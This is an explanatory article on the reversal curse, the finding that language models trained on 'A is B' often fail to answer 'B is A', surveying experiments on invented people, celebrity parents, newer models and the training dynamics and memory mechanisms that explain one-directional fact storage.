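# The reversal curse and the limits of what language models infer from trained facts

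## What would it mean for a language model to learn a fact?

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained on "A is B" often becomes no more likely to answer A when asked about B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure. A related limit is that a model may correctly answer questions about two facts it learned separately but fail a question that requires both, unless it writes out the intermediate step. Both limits affect how far trained knowledge, and perhaps trained values, carry over to situations that the training text did not contain.

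Berglund and colleagues ran their main experiment on fictitious people. One training sentence reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and GPT-4 invented both the director and the film. The sentence is simple enough to show what learning a fact involves, for a person and for a model.

### How a fact gets into a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Models of this kind are called autoregressive: each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, and the model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

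loss = − [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

Here P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss falls as P rises, so training on the Barrington sentence makes the film's title more probable after "Daphne Barrington is the director of".

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of general text, such as web pages, papers and code. In finetuning, they continue training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of single tokens. Experiments on invented facts mostly use finetuning, because pretraining a new large model for each test would cost too much.

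A fact can also reach a model without any training. If a user pastes the Barrington sentence into the prompt, it becomes part of the model's context, the text the model is currently processing. The weights don't change, and the sentence is gone once the conversation ends. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used this difference as a control in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They trained small open models on invented facts, then put the same questions to the trained model without the fact in its prompt and to the original model with it. Under lenient grading, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact and 91% with it. So when a trained model fails such a question, the cause is seldom the question's difficulty.

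The model's own output becomes part of its context too, which is why writing out steps can help. Suppose another training document states that "A Journey Through Time" premiered in Lisbon, and a user asks in which city Daphne Barrington's film premiered. This is a two-hop question because it needs two facts in sequence. The question leaves out the title that links them, which is called the bridge entity. A model that first writes "Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" then has the title in its context and can use it to recall the city. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. If the model must reply with the city alone, any linking has to take place inside the network before the first word of the answer, which is called latent reasoning.

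### What a person can do with the sentence

When people read the Barrington sentence and believe it, they gain several abilities at once, but each ability has to be tested separately in a model.

| What a person can do | A matching test for a model |
|---|---|
| Restate the fact | Does "Daphne Barrington made 'A Journey Through Time'" become a more probable sentence? |
| Answer from the name | What did Daphne Barrington direct? |
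| Answer from the film | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? |
| Combine it with another fact | In which city did Daphne Barrington's film premiere? |
| Act on it | When a user wants a festival programme note about Daphne Barrington, does the model mention the film? |

Answering from the name is the forward direction because it follows the order of the training sentence, and answering from the film is the reverse direction.

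In practice, a model can repeat a fact that it cannot use. One fact invented by O'Neill and colleagues is that Zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked models whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The reply "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passed their lenient grading but failed their strict grading, because it states the fact without answering the question. After training on a bare statement in two fixed formats, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading.

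Learning a fact should also leave unchanged the facts that don't depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) lists what should follow when researchers alter one fact in a model. If they give the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also treat Prince as that person's sibling, and the change should hold when Prince is called by his full name. Prince's mother should stay the same. By the same reasoning, a model that names Daphne Barrington as the director of every film has not learned that she directed "A Journey Through Time", even though it answers correctly when asked who did.

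Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on documents stating that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is nearer 350 °F), and then had it write code for a smart oven. They also checked whether the model held to the false figure when a second model argued against it. Their standard is closer to what people ordinarily mean by belief. A model could pass every test in the table and still fail this standard by abandoning the Barrington fact at the first objection.

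Philosophers disagree about how much of this knowledge requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions into conditions for a language model to meet. Under the strictest notion of belief among them, a model believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. No person meets that condition. Much research on language models has used a far weaker condition, that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills a blank such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer "Berlin" there but "Hamburg" when the question is reworded. A useful standard lies somewhere between these two, and the rows of the table are one way to divide that range.

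Some conclusions are also only probable. A person who hears that Mary grew up in France and attended French schools will assume that she speaks French natively. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of a model's facts support inferences of this looser kind. They called a fact active if the model can build on it in a given task, and inert if the model can only recall it. They finetuned models on arbitrary labels for relations the models already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia. A model that learned to pair Paris with crab should then pair Munich with crab if it can draw on its knowledge of geography. Across eleven models and 70 relations, recall of the original relation predicted success less well than how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relation from the model's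 internal activity before finetuning.

These results are a reason to distinguish what a model stored in training, what it can retrieve when asked a particular question, and what it can work out while answering. A wrong answer to "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" does not by itself show which of these is missing.

### Reasoning out of context

Several of the tests require a model to go beyond the words it trained on without help from the prompt, which is called out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally, whereas one that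 first writes "1989" has done part of the reasoning in context.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier definition and tested whether models could act on facts stated in their training data. The researchers finetuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including the facts that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?". The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the models had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. To pass, a model had to combine the two facts and reply in German.

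In both cases, the model's weights store the premises, and the model answers without writing out any reasoning steps. Published definitions differ somewhat in their details, and Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model inferred an answer or had memorized it.

### Two ways to score an answer

The simpler measure is exact-match accuracy. The researcher asks "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", has the model pick its most probable token at each step, and counts the answer as correct only if it matches "Daphne Barrington". The score is easy to interpret but coarse. If training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model's answer would still count as wrong. Exact match also suits names better than descriptions, because a model can word a description correctly in many ways.

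The finer measure looks at the probabilities themselves. Berglund and colleagues, in the reversal study, computed the log-probability of the correct name given the film and compared it with that of another name drawn at random from the same training set:

difference = log P(correct name | description) − log P(random name | description)

With natural logarithms, a log-probability of −10 means a chance of about 1 in 22,000. If the correct name's log-probability is higher than the random name's by 1, the model gives the correct name about 2.7 times the probability of the random one. If training on the forward sentence taught the model anything about the reverse, the average difference should be above zero. The random name should come from the same training set because finetuning can make all the names in that set more probable, whatever the question. The researchers averaged over ten wordings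 for each of 30 facts and tested statistically whether the log-probabilities of correct and random names differed.

Multiple choice falls between these two. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reused the Barrington dataset and checked whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. This tests recognition rather than recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traced both through training and found that they emerge at different points, in the same order across model families and sizes.

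The choice of measure can change the conclusion. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the early ones. In 54 cases from the runs that used repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the original rise in that fact's log-probability remained. An exact-match score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the weights hold nothing about the fact. The evidence is much stronger if there is no difference in log-probability either, though it still covers only the prompts the researchers tried.

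### Why researchers invent the facts

Experimenters rarely know exactly what was in a model's pretraining data. If a model can name both a film star's mother and that mother's famous son, it may have inferred one from the other, or both may have been in the data. Two-hop questions raise the same doubt, since some web page may already state the combined answer. Synthetic facts, which researchers make up, remove most of this doubt. The researchers decide in which order the model sees a fact, how often, and what else appears in the same document. Lampinen and colleagues even replaced ordinary words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". In their simpler tests, they also confirmed that a model without the extra training scored near chance, which indicates that it had not seen the answers before.

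This method is limited because training on a few thousand short documents about imaginary celebrities is very different from pretraining, where a fact may appear in many settings over a long period. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) warn that models can succeed on real facts through memorization, and that failures in artificial set-ups can reveal little about how leading models learn. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were more fragile than believable ones. That weakness applies to the claim that a metal melts when cooled, but not to claims about Daphne Barrington, who conflicts with nothing a model has read.

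### The claim at stake

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which training texts most affected a model's outputs and concluded that larger models typically generalize "at a more abstract level". In other words, they claim that what a larger model learns from a text depends more on the text's meaning and less on its wording. Such meaning-level generalization would carry over to anything that shares the training text's meaning, including situations the text never described.

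Whether a model can use what it has learned also matters for its values, because no developer can write a training example for every situation the model will face. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its models to have, favours good judgment over strict rules partly because judgment "can adapt to novel situations". It also says that judgment combined with a few well-understood rules should generalize better than unexplained constraints. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) raises the risk that a model might memorize the constitution without internalizing it, much as a model might recite the Barrington sentence without being able to use it.

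Simple facts make a good test of the claim because the right answer is not in dispute. People can disagree about what honesty requires in an unfamiliar case, but if Daphne Barrington is the director of the film, then the director of the film is Daphne Barrington. A learner that had absorbed the content of that sentence, and not just its wording, should get better at answering both who Daphne Barrington is and who directed the film.

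One reply is that a language model learns to predict what people write, not what is true, so it could have inferred the reversed fact and still not state it. Berglund and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that learning to predict text should be enough for the model to state the reversed fact. People often write the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor that has seen one order should give the other a higher probability.

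It is less certain that findings about facts apply to values. Developers teach values through many varied examples and explanations, and a model might learn well from these while missing the reverse of one obscure sentence. The claim also concerns a trend, so a failure in any single model doesn't refute it. A failure that stayed the same size as models grew would be evidence against it, at least for facts of that kind.

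## Do models trained on "A is B" learn "B is A"?

In controlled experiments in 2023, models that had learned an invented fact in one order did no better than chance when a question required the other order. Berglund and colleagues found this in models they finetuned, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found it independently in small models they trained from scratch. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

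### The experiment on invented people

Berglund and colleagues divided 90 invented celebrities, including Daphne Barrington, into three groups of 30. In the name-first group, every training sentence put the name before the description, as the Barrington sentence does. In the description-first group, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the last group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents in total. Each document mentioned only one celebrity.

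The researchers finetuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). They then tested each fact from the two one-order groups with ten wordings that the training data did not contain. The largest model gave these exact-match scores:

| What the question asks for | Training used the same order | Training used the opposite order |
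|---|---|---|
| The name, given the description | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| The description, given the name | 50.0% | 0.1% |

The top row is more informative because exact match is a fair test for names. A model guessing at random among the 30 names in a group would have scored 3.3%.

The log-probabilities also showed no sign that the models had learned the reverse direction. The researchers trained each of the four sizes three times, and none of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference between the correct name and a random one. In one run of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47 and the random name −10.28. A sample of thirty facts could be too small to detect a slight benefit, but in eleven of the twelve runs the correct name was on average a little less probable than the random one.

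Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the paper's introduction on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter pointed to a blog post that seemed to report a counterexample. Its author had finetuned GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise and found that the model could then name him from the description. Berglund and colleagues replied that the training might have made "Tom Cruise" a likelier answer to any question. The experiment could not rule this out because its data contained only one name.

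### Attempts to make the reversal work

One failed set-up would be weak evidence, so Berglund and colleagues looked for one in which models did generalize in reverse. The main experiment already included two things that might help. It used paraphrases, which earlier work had shown make it easier for models to use trained facts, and its both-orders group gave the model 30 examples of facts stated each way. Neither led to any reverse answers.

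Reverse accuracy stayed near zero across 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. The smallest GPT-3 was also trained on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. It then gave the right name 99.9% of the time in the trained direction and scored 0.0% in reverse, though this was a single run.

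Another variation used prompt tuning, which leaves Llama's weights unchanged and trains only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input. The training data was 30 wordings of the Barrington fact. After training, the model predicted the name "Daphne Barrington" about as well from descriptions of other people as from her own.

These sentences all state who somebody is, but a further experiment used instructions. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Some Llama-1 models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer X with Y", where X is the question and Y is the answer, and others on "Answer with Y when you see X". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn what the instructions meant.

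On the remaining pairs, the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7% when it had put the answer first. The researchers think even these few correct answers were luck, because a model can sometimes answer correctly by repeating a trained answer that happens to fit the question. Accuracy in the answer-first condition varied between 0% and 7% during training, with no upward trend.

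This result extends the finding to instructions that describe a behaviour, such as "Answer with Y when you see X". The model had 1,000 demonstrations of how to carry out such instructions, but it still did not connect the question to an answer that came before it in the text.

### A failure of logic or of learning?

Because identity is symmetric, the models seem to fail at an elementary deduction. Berglund and colleagues call this description a simplification. They mainly argue that the models fail at meta-learning, or using experience with earlier data to learn better from new data.

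The argument starts from a regularity in how people write. Let n be a name and d a description, and suppose that "n is d" occurs in a body of text. Let n′ and d′ be a name and a description from the same text, paired at random. Then, the researchers claim,

P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′")

A document that states a fact in one order often states it in the other order too, so the reversed fact is more likely to follow than a random pairing. For example, a writer may state that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model could learn this regularity in pretraining without any grasp of logic, but the log-probabilities show no evidence of it.

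The researchers base the inequality on intuition about how people write and did not count cases in a real corpus, though it is hard to doubt for directors and composers.

Several LessWrong commenters objected that "A is B" often does not imply "B is A". "Ben is swimming" does not imply "swimming is Ben", and "a white horse is a horse" does not imply "a horse is a white horse". One suggested that people reverse only particular patterns, such as a creator and a created work, and that a model that fails to reverse them lacks knowledge about composers more than it lacks logic.

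This explanation doesn't fit the experiment well. Each description was meant to pick out one person. GPT-3 models of every size also reversed the same statements almost perfectly when the prompt included the statement and three worked examples, so they could evidently treat such sentences as reversible. Berglund and colleagues added that even a one-way relation should lead a model to associate B with A to some degree. After training on "A mothered B", for example, A is a reasonable guess in other sentences about B, such as "B knows A". They found no sign of this weaker association.

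### Models trained from scratch on biographies

Another commenter suspected that finetuning itself caused the failure, because a pretrained model already treats "Daphne Barrington" as the name of nobody in particular and finetuning has to overcome this. The commenter predicted that order would matter less for facts learned in pretraining, at least in strong models. The influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues were indirect evidence against this prediction.

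Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training models from scratch on generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The name always came first, and because the models were trained from scratch, they could not have learned a fact in the other order from a web page.

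They then tested what they call inverse search, which means naming a person from their attributes. The task had ten versions of varying difficulty. The hardest asked for the full name given only a birth date, which more than one person might share. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. With 400 possible first names, a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

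To teach the models the task, Allen-Zhu and Li trained them on inverse questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Berglund and colleagues had also included examples in both orders, but for only 30 people, compared with 50,000 here. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on the biographies first and the questions later, and others on both together from the start.

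Accuracy on reverse questions about the people held back for testing was virtually 0%, even on the easiest version. The models had certainly stored the biographies, since those trained on five rewordings per person with shuffled sentences answered forward questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" with an average accuracy above 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that inverse search failed even when a person's name appeared after some of that person's attributes. In one version of their data, every sentence began with the person's full name, so each name except the first followed some of the attributes. Presumably the model could predict the repeated name by copying it from the opening sentence, without connecting it to the attributes. This result counts against Berglund and colleagues' reply to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion. The commenter had proposed adding context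 to the training text, such as a second sentence beginning "She also wrote", so that a reference to Barrington would follow the film's title. They answered that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" contains both orders, so the reversal curse would not apply to it.

Moving the name so that it first appeared after some of the attributes did improve accuracy. In one arrangement, the biography ended with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". But the researchers note that the question then followed the order of the training text, so it no longer tested reversal.

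The failure persisted when the training data covered up to five million people, when the models were 5.5 times larger, and across three model designs. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from these results and from tests of GPT-4 that the limit may be inherent in generative language models and "not easily overcome by scaling up". But their controlled experiments covered a narrow range of model sizes, all well under a billion parameters, and trained the models on biographies alone, without the varied text from which a model might learn how facts behave. Berglund and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model that had been trained on such text, but they introduced the facts only in finetuning. Neither study pretrained a large model on ordinary text with one-directional facts mixed in, which would be the most direct test but very expensive.

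### Real facts and the celebrity test

The evidence from facts about the real world is broader but harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their mothers and fathers. It did so 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it gave the celebrity's name in 33% of cases. In the best-known example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

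The 79% and 33% are measured on different sets of pairs. The researchers asked the second question only about parents GPT-4 had already named, so the forward score on those pairs is necessarily 100%, and the gap is wider than 79% against 33%. The scoring behind the 33% was also lenient, because a parent may have several children, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as success.

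Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, and the researchers call their conclusions from this test tentative. They suspect that the training text usually names the celebrity before the parent. Other causes could also contribute. For example, many people may share the parent's name, so answering "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" requires a search that asking for Tom Cruise's mother does not. The researchers later agreed that the example was poorly chosen because Cruise's mother has gone by different names.

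GPT-4 might also have declined to answer because OpenAI had trained it to protect the privacy of people who are not public figures. To check this, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 models without such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Privacy training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though this result doesn't rule out the other causes.

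Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry in text whose order is fixed. They gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the one after or before it. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The Bible was an exception because its verses are numbered. GPT-4 could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number, so it only had to recall forwards.

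Commenters on LessWrong also debated whether the reversal curse matters. One argued that if a useful system departs from an ideal without practical harm, the ideal may be wrong. Hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the commenter said, and if many people did, the answer would be in the training text. One of the paper's authors agreed that the curse was probably not a great handicap in practice, since many facts appear in both orders and nobody had noticed the problem before. Another replied that a model meant for new scientific work would need recent or underrated facts, which few texts state at all.

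Another commenter used an analogy from databases to explore what the failure shows about how models learn. A well-organized database stores an address once and has every record point to it, while a faster but less tidy one copies the address into each record. A language model might likewise hold separate versions of what people regard as one fact. The commenter warned that alignment methods that happen to depend on this duplication could stop working on later models whose knowledge is more unified.

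### Do people have the same trouble?

People also recall things less well backwards. Most can recite the alphabet or a poem quickly only forwards. Psychologists have studied the effect in lists and strings of digits, and some think forward and backward recall use different mechanisms. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Li and Lewandowsky in which changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. They also cite research in which other primates often failed to reverse an association they had learned in one temporal order.

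These findings make the reversal curse seem less strange, but it only loosely resembles the human effect. Reciting a poem backwards means reordering many items, whereas the Barrington sentence links only two. People are also just slower and make more mistakes in the backward direction, while the models in the main experiment showed no ability to reverse at all. The researchers knew of no human effect that stark.

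A fair comparison with people would also have to account for timing. Someone who has just read the Barrington sentence still has it in mind, which is closer to a model with the sentence in its prompt. A person who learned the fact weeks ago is a better counterpart to a finetuned model. In the LessWrong thread, commenters sketched an experiment in which one group would name Tom Cruise's mother and another would name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Some expected people to do worse at naming the son, as GPT-4 did. One expected the opposite, because many people would recognize the mother's name without being able to produce it.

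One of the paper's authors speculated that people, too, learn in one direction. He or she suggested that a person who wants to remember a fact goes over it in both orders, as a student of Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house", and so learns the missing direction without noticing. If so, people and models differ less in how they form associations than in what they do with new information. No experiment in the paper tests this idea.

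In one test, Allen-Zhu and Li hid one character of common four-character Chinese idioms and asked GPT-4 to restore it. GPT-4 was right 90.6% of the time for the last character and 17.6% for the first. They estimate, without having measured it, that a Chinese speaker with a middle-school education would restore the first character more than 80% of the time. Few readers of Chinese would show as large a gap between the two positions as GPT-4 did.

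### Newer models

All the models described so far date from 2023 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 later models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, a direct question names the item that comes first in the article and asks for the later one, and a reverse question does the opposite. If an article mentions the band Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, where it played its first show, the reverse question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

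The researchers wanted to separate facts that a model lacks from facts it has encoded but cannot recall. They gave each model the original passage, cut off before the fact's object, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied the object, either by completing the passage or by answering a question about it. By this standard, the strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about its encoded facts when it had to reply at once. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

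A gap of 9 points is far smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrities' parents, but the two tests are not comparable. Berglund and colleagues picked a kind of fact that people nearly always state in one order. A fact from Wikipedia may appear on hundreds of other pages, some of which state it in the reverse order. GPT-5's correct reverse answers may therefore come from training text that already had the reverse order. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Other writers are most likely to restate facts in different ways when the subject is widely read.

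The study shows that strong models can answer most reverse questions about reasonably prominent facts, though the reverse direction remains harder. But it is not a sound retest of the reversal curse, because it cannot show whether GPT-5, trained on the Barrington sentence alone, would become more likely to name her as the film's director. To find out, researchers would have to train a current model on invented facts stated in only one order and repeat the comparison with random names.

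Calderon and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second test, in which the models chose among four answers. The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

Another possible explanation is that a list of options that includes Oasis puts the band's name into the prompt, so the model can recall in the forward direction where Oasis first played. It could then recognize the right answer without a link from the club to the band. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting a model propose candidates and check each one. A LessWrong commenter got GPT-4 to do this in 2023 by asking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and telling it to list famous people with their mothers if it didn't know. GPT-4 usually arrived at Tom Cruise.

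## Why does next-token training store a fact in one direction?

Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" adjusts the weights a model uses to predict the film from the name. Predicting the name from the film can depend on different weights, which this sentence does not train. Most explanations of the reversal curse build on this point, which can be demonstrated exactly in a very small model.

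### One training step, worked by hand

Suppose a model knows six tokens: the names Barrington, Hawthorne and Tereshkova, and the descriptions director, composer and cosmonaut. Every text is two tokens long. The model consists of a table of scores, W, with a row for each token it might read and a column for each token that might come next. To make a prediction, it takes the row of the token it has just read and turns the scores into probabilities:

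P(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ exp(W[x, v]), summing over all six tokens v

All scores start at zero, so each token has a probability of 1/6, or 17%, whatever came before. The model now trains on the text "Barrington director". The loss is −log P(director | Barrington), and its slope with respect to each score in Barrington's row is

P(y | Barrington) − 1 if y is "director", and P(y | Barrington) otherwise.

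That gives −5/6 for "director" and +1/6 for the other five tokens. The remaining rows do not appear in the loss at all, so their slopes are zero. Gradient descent subtracts each slope, multiplied by a learning rate, from the matching score. A learning rate of 3, chosen here to make the effect easy to see, produces this table:

| Token read | Barrington | Hawthorne | Tereshkova | director | composer | cosmonaut |
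|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hawthorne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tereshkova | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| director | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| composer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosmonaut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "director" after "Barrington" has risen from 17% to 80%, but the probability of "Barrington" after "director" is still 17%, the same as for the other two names. Further steps on the same text would raise the forward probability towards 100% and leave the reverse probability at 17%. Berglund and colleagues measured the difference in log-probability between the correct name and a random one in GPT-3, and in this example that difference is exactly zero.

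Examples of reversal don't help this model either. If it also trains on two other pairs in both orders, Hawthorne with the composer and Tereshkova with the cosmonaut, four more rows change. The row for "director" stays at zero because nothing follows that token in the training text.

The table could store the reversed fact, since the row for "director" could hold a score of 2.5 as easily as the row for "Barrington". But the loss doesn't depend on the score in the "director" row. A loss that treated both orders alike would store the reversed fact too, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that it might also teach a model trained on "John is tall" to write "tall is John".

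### What changes in a real network

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, represents tokens as vectors and passes them through many layers of weights that all facts share, instead of keeping a separate row of predictions for each token. Training on one sentence therefore changes predictions for other sentences, so a model trained on one wording of a fact can answer a question that uses another. One might expect these shared weights to let the model recall the fact in the reverse direction too.

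Berglund and colleagues offer a brief sketch of why a model trained on "A is B" doesn't also learn "B is A". The training update may change the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later need to predict A from B. The researchers add that this does not rule out a network that has learned, through meta-learning, to store such information in both directions.

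Zhu and colleagues turned a similar idea into a proof. In their simplest model, every token has a fixed random vector, and the score of token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix that training adjusts. The table above is the special case in which the tokens' vectors do not overlap. Random vectors overlap slightly, so a step on "Barrington director" also changes the reverse score a little. The theorem limits how much this can help. For any small ε, if the vectors are long enough, then with high probability

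reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed at or above 93% of its starting value. The required length grows with the number of facts and the vocabulary size, but in the researchers' experiments a length on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

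They then proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. Each text has three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as parent and child. The model is trained on some pairs in both orders and the rest in only one. The proof assumes that each entity is a single token, that the weights start at zero and that the last token read does not attend to itself. Under these conditions, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1 as training continues, but the probability of the reversed answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. The prediction again depends on one row of a matrix, the row for the entity the model has just read.

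The same reasoning applies to two-hop questions. Training on "A → B" and "B → C" in separate texts raises the score of B given A and the score of C given B, but not the score of C given A. In this simplified setting, a model that learns which film a director made and where that film premiered therefore doesn't learn to go directly from the director to the city.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the result held outside their assumptions by training a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. Averaged over ten runs, the network did no better on the untrained order than a uniform guess over its 800 tokens. The scores linking each pair were large in every trained direction and close to zero in the others.

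These set-ups may make the failure look more inevitable than it is, because each held-out entity occurs in only one fact and the model never practises predicting anything from it. Real entities appear in many sentences. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) avoided this weakness by using 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, for 40,000 statements in all. It held back the reverse of only 200 facts, so the model had plenty of practice with the entities and with reversal. Next-token training still left accuracy on the 200 held-out reversals near zero.

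The proof also cannot show that a large network pretrained on varied text would fail to learn a general rule for reversing facts, because it covers only a one-layer model with a single effective matrix, which has little capacity to learn such a rule.

### Where the network keeps the fact

Research on how transformers recall facts gives the matrix picture some physical detail. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) shows that the feed-forward block has almost the same form as a lookup memory:

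output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The input x is compared with each row of K, called a key. The better a key matches, the more its value, the corresponding row of V, contributes to the output. Under the paper's hypothesis, a key matches a pattern in the text so far, and its value represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. Such a memory has a built-in direction, from what the model has read to what comes next.

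In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this lookup happens. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated them with noise added to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Apart from states just before the prediction, restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token helped most. Restoring the feed-forward output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

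The researchers then wrote new facts into the network. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they computed a key k from the subject's name and a value v that made the model answer "Paris". They then changed one weight matrix just enough to map k to v. Berglund and colleagues note that these edits are not bidirectional, which fits with facts being stored under their subject. The evidence is indirect, because ordinary training may not store facts where these edits write them.

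Later work on editing is consistent with this explanation. An autoregressive model reads from left to right, so it reads the subject before a relation that appears to the subject's right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) argues that the model therefore builds up facts about the subject in general and selects the relevant one later, at the position where it makes its prediction. The paper reports that editing methods for autoregressive models improve answers to reverse questions by less than three percentage points.

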